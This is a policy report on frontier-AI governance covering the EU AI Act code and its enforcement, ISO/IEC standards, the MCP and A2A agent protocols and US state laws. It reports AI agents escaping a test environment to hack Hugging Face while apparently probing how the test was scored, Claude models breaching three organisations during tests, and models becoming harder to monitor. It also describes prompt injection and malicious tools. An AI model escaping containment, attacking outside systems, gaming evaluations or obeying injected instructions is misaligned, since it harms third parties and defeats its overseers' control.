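Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported in August 2025 that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed in full. Google signed despite its concern that the EU's AI rules could hold back innovation.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that the other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach. Its choice suggests that the rules closest to what developers already did were the easiest to accept. Copyright duties affect the data that every developer needs, and companies had no earlier industry text to prepare them for those duties.

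Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It said that the code restricted innovation, created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer has signed either. These companies still have to comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

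The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the code. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, but none of the eight missing from the later list was a frontier developer. The safety chapter concerns only a few companies, and most of the best-known ones accepted it, apart from Meta and the Chinese developers.

Signing also took relatively little extra work for a company that already had a framework, because it could adapt its existing process. A company that refused had to devise and defend its own method under the same law. The code thus resembles the coordination game in which following takes little effort, since the law gave companies a reason to choose some method of compliance and the code made one method easier than the others.

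### Enforcement begins with questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine model providers, demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps, as described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

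The AI Office had a small staff for this work. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office employed 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. A year earlier, the chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

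In late August 2026 the Commission sent its first information requests. It did not name the recipients, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, put their number at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. The news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that they included Chinese companies, and notes that a request does not establish a violation.

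Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The code's safety chapter covers all three, so officials could draw questions from it within weeks of gaining their powers, including for companies that had not signed it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarised the report without independently verifying it, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

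The Commission asked both companies more questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Their concern is well founded, because the AI Office can do little to challenge a company's conclusion that a risk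 is acceptable if it cannot repeat the company's tests.

### An attack that began inside a test

Much of this stems from an incident on 11–13 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents in what was meant to be a closed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

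On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

A hacking attack by a model that escapes its developer's control combines two of the four risks that the code requires companies to assess, but the Act may not apply to it, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that such models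 and pre-market tests generally fall outside the Act, so an incident in a controlled test may go unregulated.

A Commission official responded to this argument in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading has some practical appeal, since an attack on an outside platform is no longer research in any ordinary sense. But Article 2(8) depends on whether a provider has placed the model on the market, and a model that escapes has not obviously been placed there. The official's reading would also make the Act apply rather late, because the duty to contain a model is most useful before it escapes.

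*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, examines four readings of the Act's provisions on scope that could also bring internal models within the law. One relies on the rule that the Act covers a provider who puts an AI system into service. A company arguably does this when it gives its staff in the EU an internal system built on a new model.

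The Act uses "putting into service" only for AI systems, while a model has to be placed on the market. Apollo Research does not think this excludes internal models, because frontier developers usually connect them to tools and permissions. This makes the models part of a system, and recital 97 of the Act then treats them as placed on the market too.

The same recital also supports the other side. It would exempt a company's own model from the duties when the model is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the recital excludes models used before release solely for research, development or prototyping. A recital guides the interpretation of a law without creating duties, so neither side can settle the matter by quoting it. In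 a summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, Pistillo concedes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, unlike California's law, which expressly mentions internal deployment.

The Commission can also cite the code, under which OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risk throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release, and to have frameworks that take account of models they are still developing. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover the life cycle. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it is based on. If Article 2(8) excludes the test, breaking a promise about it may damage a company's standing with the AI Office without giving the office grounds for a fine.

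Anthropic's incidents may be easier to bring under the Act. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that they involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not cover tests on a model Anthropic was already selling. For models that only their developers use, the argument that the rules largely do not apply looks stronger on the present text, though a court could decide otherwise.

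### How much of the norm is European

The companies' early texts gave the code its basic design, in which a developer measures capabilities against thresholds and strengthens its precautions as the model passes them. This supports the expectation that the first usable text becomes the reference. The companies had advantages besides speed: they had the most experience testing frontier models, they had their own workshops with the chairs, and the code would be of little use without their signatures. Governments had also helped, since 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

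Providers also influence the code through its definitions. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety and security chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice, but most of the people advancing it work for the same companies or test their models. If providers adopt better tests, the code becomes more demanding without an amendment. If they all neglect a subject, the AI Office will find it harder to show that any one of them has fallen short.

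The EU changed companies' obligations more than their methods. It made risk management a legal duty for models on its market, chose four risks that every signatory must cover, set deadlines for reporting incidents and gave a public authority the right to ask for evidence. It could do this because developers did not want to leave its market and because it had the power to fine them, not because it acted first.

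These changes may also affect users outside Europe, because a developer usually tests and secures the same model for every market. But a company can send incident reports and documents to the AI Office without giving them to any other government.

The code leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the companies. The Commission could change this by rejecting a company's justification and ordering it to restrict or withdraw a model. Until it does, the code mainly requires companies to explain their judgement to a regulator.

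## The ISO/IEC committee on AI and the agent protocols written by companies

A regulator backed the EU code of practice, but developers were free to ignore the standards of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. They could also ignore the protocols that Anthropic and Google released for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. SC 42 took about four years to produce its best-known standard, and adoption of its work has been patchy. Competing developers adopted the agent protocols within months.

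### One country, one vote

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). The American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. But the conveners of its five main working groups came from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and the United States, according to a history of SC 42 by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

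In December 2020, ISO counted 31 countries participating in the committee and six published standards. ITU later counted 48 participating members, and by June 2026 ISO listed more than 40 published documents and almost 50 in development.

Companies cannot be members of the ISO/IEC committee. Their employees take part through a national standards body, which sends experts to the working groups and decides its votes in a national "mirror committee". BIS, India's standards body, explains that individual experts help write the working draft, but that from the committee stage onwards each country responds to the text through its mirror committee.

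Each country has one vote, so the United States and China have no more votes than members with smaller AI industries. Companies have no vote, but multinationals can influence the votes of several countries. Several people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large technology companies place experts on the national mirror committees of several countries at once. An enquiry draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If 40 countries vote, a company can defeat the draft if its employees persuade 11 mirror committees to object on technical grounds.

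This would be hard to organise, because each mirror committee has other members who may disagree. It would also be hard to detect. Roberts and Ziosi note that many standards bodies do not publish who proposed a standard or who helped draft it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard in October 2019 and approved the project a year later. ISO and IEC published the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, 50 months after the advisory group began and 38 months after the project's approval. ChatGPT appeared 13 months before publication, when the committee had already been drafting for two years.

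The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, including the effects on people outside the organisation, and choose controls to deal with them. They can omit controls listed in the standard's annex if they justify doing so. The organisation then audits its own system, and its leaders review the results and correct any failings.

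A frontier developer could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still have great freedom to decide whether to release a model. If it identifies a risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it must assess and treat that risk. But the standard does not specify a test, a score above which a model counts as too dangerous, or a point at which the developer must delay a release. Two developers with similar models could both be certified even if one released its model and the other withheld its model as too dangerous. Under the EU code, a regulator could at least question the decision to release.

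Anthropic announced its certification under the standard in 2025, and the following year its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. The incidents illustrate the certificate's limits. They do not show that Anthropic violated the standard, which has no specific rule for containing a model during a hacking test.

Most of the committee's follow-up work on ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns organisations and auditors, including the guidance on implementation that it is now drafting.

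### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi provide the fullest account of how people in and around the formal standards bodies see those bodies' work on advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts, whom they chose for their knowledge rather than at random (purposive sampling). For as much variety as possible, they spoke to people who write standards, people in rival organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who decide whether to use the standards. The last two groups were a check on the first, whose members have an interest in their own institution writing more standards.

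The interviews focused on fairness in large language models. After years of work on fairness, researchers had good methods for systems that do one task. If software sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject", an engineer can rebalance the training data, alter the algorithm or correct the results, and then compare how often each group is invited. A language model produces text, and thousands of companies may build different products on it, so no single rate shows whether it portrays the world fairly. SC 42 has published a specification on treating unwanted bias, but it covers classification and regression, the tasks of older systems.

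Roberts and Ziosi found four problems.

**Adoption.** Companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption was generally low. Consortia and AI safety institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose as standards, and some interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. In some industries one dominant buyer can make its suppliers obtain a certificate, but AI developers sell to so many sectors that few customers have that power. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate for a particular model could lose its value soon after an auditor issues it.

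**Values.** Standards committees expect members to argue on technical grounds, and many interviewees doubted that this suits questions such as what counts as fair. One cited the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. This interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on the rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy, which engineers can measure, and leaves the moral question aside.

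**Participation.** Interviewees praised the range of countries in SC 42, and one called it the most diverse standards process they had taken part in. But civil society groups, smaller companies and poorer countries were under-represented. One interviewee said that large companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Delegates from poorer countries often abstained because they had been unable to follow the discussion.

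The committee's procedures take too long for a technology that changes every few months, and experts do not yet agree on how to measure fairness in language models. Interviewees also thought that the available shortcuts were still slow and made it easier for companies to get a text approved without close scrutiny.

Efforts to widen participation made the process slower. Some interviewees said that newcomers who were unable to attend every meeting reopened points on which members had almost agreed, and that other newcomers misunderstood the procedure. One estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months, the former length of ISO's shortest ordinary track, to become comfortable with the process. The delays therefore seem to come more from irregular attendance than from the number of participants. Long-term grants, which several interviewees wanted for academics and poorer countries,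 might improve both speed and participation.

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Interviewees said these companies had no tradition of working in standards bodies and little reason to start, since they can sell a model without an ISO standard. They preferred to work in faster organisations that write similar documents.

Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for their variety, so the number who held an opinion would not show how common it is among standards experts. They did not compare how long projects with broad and narrow participation took, so the claim that inclusion slowed the work rests on participants' impressions. They acknowledge that one case cannot represent all of advanced AI. Agreement on values may be particularly hard to reach for fairness, whereas almost everyone wants to prevent a model from helping to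 build a biological weapon. However, tests for that danger involve more secrecy than tests for fairness. ISO funded the research through a grant, although the findings are unflattering to it.

### Leave the frontier to others, or update ISO's methods

Based on these findings, Roberts and Ziosi propose that the formal bodies keep to established, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster partners. An ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate its model before release and specify who should be responsible for the evaluation. A consortium such as MLCommons, which publishes tests of AI performance and safety, would supply the test and replace it when it no longer suits newer models. Standards bodies could then keep their careful procedures, and test questions could be changed without a three-year process.

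This depends on good relations between the two sides. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI have formal liaison status with SC 42, which gives them access to its documents. ISO's June 2026 liaison list did not include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, or the Linux Foundation, which now looks after both main agent protocols. Roberts and Ziosi found that links with the AI safety institutes were also weak.

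A more serious objection is that the proposal could give the most important decisions to the organisations with the narrowest membership. The choice of test largely determines whether a dangerous model passes. If ISO requires an evaluation and a consortium of developers defines it, the developers gain the authority of an international standard without persuading 48 countries. Government safety institutes would be a better partner in this respect, but they would need enough staff and access to models. The EU also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for its own law, which shows that a standards body can produce a text that does not meet a regulator's needs even on an apparently settled subject such as quality management.

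*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ISO-style bodies should take on more of the technical layer. It proposes an "AI risk manifest", a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. The manifest would identify the system and its purpose, describe the training data, and report results on matters such as bias, energy use and known weaknesses. It would also link these facts to the categories used in different laws. Each country would keep its own limits, but companies could report the evidence once in a common format.

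In one example, a hospital system reports a disparate impact ratio of 0.87, meaning that the less favoured group receives a good outcome 87% as often as the other. Under the American four-fifths rule, this figure would not be flagged because it is above 0.80. A British regulator could apply a different test to the same number. The manifest would thus make the disagreement about fairness easier to deal with, without resolving it.

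Wasi and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that standards fall behind the technology. They reply that the format could have a stable core, revised every few years, and modules that change more often. They would limit frequent changes to the modules because too many revisions would exhaust companies and force them to renew certificates constantly. The second objection is that standards favour large companies. They reply that smaller companies already suffer more from having to satisfy several incompatible regimes.

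They also recognise that a company could fill in the file dishonestly. A digital signature proves that nobody has changed a reported result since the company signed it, but not that the company ran a fair test. They propose that independent auditors repeat the evaluation on the same data. They want governments to fund better evaluation methods too, because without these the manifest could encourage "compliance theater".

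That last concession matters most for frontier AI, because researchers still lack reliable tests for many dangerous capabilities. A common format is useful once people agree on what to measure, so the manifest helps more with fragmented paperwork than with uncertain science. It would be easy to add a field for "biological risk" but hard to fill it with a number that means the same thing for two models.

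The paper's precedents also support its case less directly than Wasi and colleagues suggest. They say ISO 27001, an information security management standard, helped companies put the EU's data protection law into practice. But ISO and IEC first published that standard in 2005, 11 years before the EU adopted the law, and it concerns an organisation's processes. Wasi and colleagues accept that AI needs rules for how a product behaves, which is harder.

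Their other main precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the American government began to require from suppliers in 2021. One of the leading formats, SPDX, came from an open-source project at the Linux Foundation, and ISO and IEC adopted the finished text the same year. This history supports using purchasing power to spread a format, as Wasi and colleagues recommend. It also fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi prefer, in which a faster body writes the technical text and ISO gives it international status.

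### From company release to foundation

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024, with a public specification and free software. MCP connects an AI application to outside tools and data. For example, a company might run an MCP server for its staff calendar. When an AI application connects, the server sends a list of its functions and the information each one needs. The application passes this list to the model. To arrange a meeting, the model supplies the names and time. The application then sends the request to the server, which adds the meeting to the calendar and returns a confirmation.

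Without a common protocol, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so ten applications and 100 tools could require 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations.

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google did so in April. In December 2025, Anthropic reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits and more than 10,000 active public servers. Automated systems download the same software many times, so the first figure is far higher than the number of users. Two direct competitors adopted Anthropic's protocol within five months of its release, which is stronger evidence that it had become the reference.

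Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025, with more than 50 partner companies. It lets agents from different suppliers work together. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, track progress and collect the result, and neither has to reveal its internal workings. An AI travel agent, for example, could ask an airline's agent to change a booking. By June 2025 more than 100 companies supported A2A, though a company can announce support without using the protocol much.

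Both companies later gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google did so on 23 June 2025, about eleven weeks after releasing its protocol. Anthropic followed on 9 December 2025, when it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | MCP | A2A |
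|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first text | Experts from national bodies | Anthropic | Google |
| Who decides on changes | National bodies, by consensus and vote | Project maintainers | Steering committee of eight companies |
| First usable text | December 2023, after 50 months | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Move to a foundation | None | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Main reason to adopt | Certificate for customers | Access to tools and data | Work with other suppliers' agents |

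The table cannot show how long Anthropic and Google worked in private before they published anything, so it makes the protocols look quicker to develop than they were. Even so, neither company had to wait for anyone's approval.

The transfers changed ownership more than day-to-day control. Under the rules in force when MCP moved, anyone could propose a change, and a small group of core maintainers decided on it. The lead maintainers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto the decision. The new foundation's board deals with money, membership and new projects, and leaves technical decisions to the maintainers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow received seats on A2A's steering committee. Governments and consumer groups can comment on either protocol but have no vote.

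A foundation nevertheless makes a protocol safer for rivals to adopt. OpenAI might hesitate to build products on a protocol that Anthropic could withdraw or alter for its own benefit. The company that wrote the protocol can make its commitment not to do this credible by giving up ownership. Anthropic lost the chance to charge for MCP, but it kept a strong influence over the design, and its models gained access to thousands of tools that others had built.

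Speed only partly explains which protocols succeeded. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before Google announced its rival, A2A. In August, IBM merged its project into A2A. A2A had more large companies behind it, which suggests that the size of the coalition mattered more than a few weeks' lead. MCP had no comparable rival when it appeared, and its free software made it easy to try.

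OpenAI was largely absent from the formal standards bodies, yet it helped found the organisation that took over MCP. Its absence from ISO probably had more to do with what each set of rules offered it than with a dislike of common rules. MCP immediately made OpenAI's products more useful to customers, while an ISO safety standard would mainly have given the company more work.

### What the protocols leave out

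MCP and A2A specify how software exchanges requests, but a correctly formatted request can still do harm. If a model asks a server to delete a company's records, MCP carries the instruction. It does not determine whether the model understood its user, whether it should have had permission to delete anything, or who has to pay for the damage.

Connecting a model to more tools also creates new dangers. An attacker can hide instructions in an e-mail or web page that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. A malicious server can offer a tool that is described as harmless but copies private data. MCP's specification says that developers should obtain users' consent and let a person refuse the use of a tool, but also that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

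The first version of MCP had no common method for checking what a user had authorised. Its developers added one four months later, in March 2025, based on an existing web standard. This sequence is typical of a fast process. Releasing early let the developers learn from real use, and they fixed a serious gap quickly, but people were already connecting models to their files and accounts before the fix.

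Neither protocol addresses the central question of frontier safety, which is whether a model is dangerous. Connecting their products brought the companies an immediate commercial benefit, so their quick agreement on the protocols is poor evidence that they could agree as quickly on safety tests.

### Official bodies catch up

The American standards agency NIST has tried to speed up the formal process with its "zero drafts" project. NIST collects comments from anyone who is interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as the starting point for a normal project. This gives people who cannot spend years in a committee a chance to influence the text. The first subjects included the documentation of datasets and models and the testing of AI systems.

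Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that this kind of consultation was no substitute for full membership. They have a point, because a committee can rewrite the draft after the public has commented. The benefit to NIST is more certain, because supplying the first draft gives the American agency an early advantage in an international body, even without an additional vote.

For agents, NIST has mostly supported what companies were already doing. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes industry-led standards and open-source protocols and supports research on agent security and identity. NIST has concentrated on gaps in the companies' protocols, such as how a company can tell which agent is acting and on whose authority. It has not proposed a rival to MCP or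 A2A.

ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 projects included none with AI agents in the title. Work on other subjects may still cover agents, but several relevant projects were at an early stage. The committee had only just begun specifications on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on what an incident report should contain. Its amendment to add generative AI to the basic vocabulary was still a draft three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

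Even classification takes SC 42 a long time. In April 2023 it agreed to hold a vote on starting a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities. In October 2024 it extended the project by nine months, over an objection from the United Kingdom (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Publication is now due at the end of April 2027, four years after the committee agreed to hold the vote.

The parent committee did not treat agents as a priority either. The published highlights of its May 2026 meeting include a new advisory group on the metaverse and a survey to find subjects for future standards, but nothing on agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

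ITU has been more active. In July 2026 it announced a focus group on trust and identity for AI agents, which planned to first meet that November. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* lists the group's intended results, including common terms, methods for agents to find and identify one another, and security benchmarks. The Next Web (2026) expected companies to establish their own de facto standards before the group made its recommendations, which is a reasonable expectation given the protocols' record so far.

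### Signs of a Chinese and an American route

American companies dominate the governance of MCP and A2A. At ITU, Chinese organisations support most of the new projects on how agents communicate.

| ITU project | Supporters | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for agents to work together | Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba, ZTE | December 2027 |
| Signalling and protocols for agent networks | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, the research academy CAICT, Uzbekistan's digital ministry | December 2027 |
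| Framework for an agent communication network | China Mobile, China Unicom, a Beijing university, the equipment group CICT | June 2028 |
| Networking for agent collaboration | China Telecom, China Unicom, CICT | December 2028 |

The first project is the closest in subject to the company protocols. ITU's *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) came from CAICT and an AI institute in Nanjing in September 2025, ten months after MCP's release and five months after A2A's. ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* sets a target date of December 2027, more than three years after MCP's release.

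The other three, all from ITU, concern the telecommunications networks that would carry agents' messages, including 5G. *Requirements and framework of AI agent communication network in IMT-2020 networks* describes mobile networks that would help agents exchange information and share tasks. *Signalling and protocol for AI-agent communication network in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* would cover message formats and interfaces, so it is closer to A2A. *Signalling and protocol considerations on networking for AI-agent collaboration* lists the IETF, the internet's engineering body, among the groups to consult.

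Chinese telephone companies have good reason to choose ITU, because they know its procedures and network operators have more influence there than in an American open-source foundation. Operators would also get a larger share of the business if agents came to depend on functions inside the mobile network. These reasons are enough to explain the choice without geopolitics, although it may also serve China's wish for more influence over international standards.

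ITU can move quickly on texts that contain no requirements, such as technical reports. It agreed one on agent communication networks on 2 July 2026, a year before the target date, according to a list of new projects that ISO (2026) circulated. Such reports can still introduce terms and ideas that later standards use.

These projects are still weak evidence of two incompatible systems. Alibaba and Ant Group both began offering services through MCP in April 2025, so two supporters of the ITU requirements already use the American protocol. ITU's *Proposal for initiating a new work item for a Technical Report* (July 2026) proposes a survey of available agent protocols. If the survey leads ITU to build on them, its standards could add network functions to MCP and A2A. For a split to occur, Chinese companies would have to give up connections they already use, either by choice or because a government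 made them.

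## The United States: state laws, federal orders and a voluntary accord

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress had passed none. The federal government had tried to stop the states and had made voluntary arrangements with the companies. This division differs from the rivalry between ISO, the EU and the developers in that a common authority exists. Congress can override state law, but it has so far been unable to agree on an act that would do so.

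### How three states came to share a text

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

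| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final text March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
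| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
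| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |

All three laws address catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. A large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces such risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also cover the security of the parameters of unreleased models and the company's internal use of its models. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use.

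New York's legislature passed its original version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original bill applied only to models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, while the final version uses California's test. MultiState adds that New York dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines.

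New York's legislature passed its bill first, but California's bill became law first, and New York's final law was modeled on it. Timing is one possible reason. Another is that California's text was more lenient and most of the companies it covers have their headquarters in California, so a governor who wanted a law that developers would accept had reason to copy it even if it had not become law first.

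Illinois then passed SB 315, whose core duties closely track the California and New York laws, according to Wilson Sonsini, but which adds the audits that New York had given up. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a yearly compliance check by an independent third party. Illinois also chose New York's 72-hour reporting deadline over California's 15 days. A developer that serves the whole country will presumably organise its reporting around the shorter deadline. Most of the vocabulary thus came from California's early law, but the later laws determined how demanding some of the duties would be in practice.

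### What counts as an incident

New York coordinated with California on incidents mainly by adopting California's terminology. The bill that New York's legislature first passed required reports of "safety incidents", but all three laws now use "critical safety incidents". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final New York text aligned some key definitions with California's but still differed markedly in other provisions.

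California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as the theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be hard to fit into these categories because it injured nobody and began inside a test, although many people would expect such a law to cover the loss of control of hundreds of agents. When states use the same definition, companies have less work to do, but the states also share any gaps in it.

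Developers must send reports to different authorities in each state. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires developers to inform both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A company may therefore have to report one event to four authorities. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, but no such rule exists yet.

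### Standards and the European code

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", in the words of the bill's digest on CalMatters. It does not require the company to follow any particular standard. The law also has no presumption of conformity like the EU's, so a company gains no legal protection by choosing ISO/IEC 42001 over its own method.

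The clause could still give a voluntary standard some force. SB 53 allows a developer to be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so if a developer writes there that it follows a certain standard for evaluating biological risks, the Attorney General can enforce that standard against it. This gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise little. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. A good threshold in an international standard could enter the law that way, though SC 42 has none.

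The EU code of practice resembles the state laws in structure more than in wording. Both call for a written framework with capability thresholds, protection for model parameters and incident reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU's AI Act for this reason. The EU published its code eleven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so the code may have had some influence on the law. A simpler explanation is that both drew on the developers' own frameworks.

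The European and Californian rules differ considerably. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. California is stricter about publication, requiring large developers to post the framework itself on their websites with limited redactions, whereas the European code asks for a summary at most. Europeans can read what a company publishes for California.

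### Washington against the states

The federal attempt to stop state AI laws began before any of the three had been signed. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. The order required the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

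Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He seems to be right on that narrow legal point, since the order cancelled no state laws and left the outcome to the courts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

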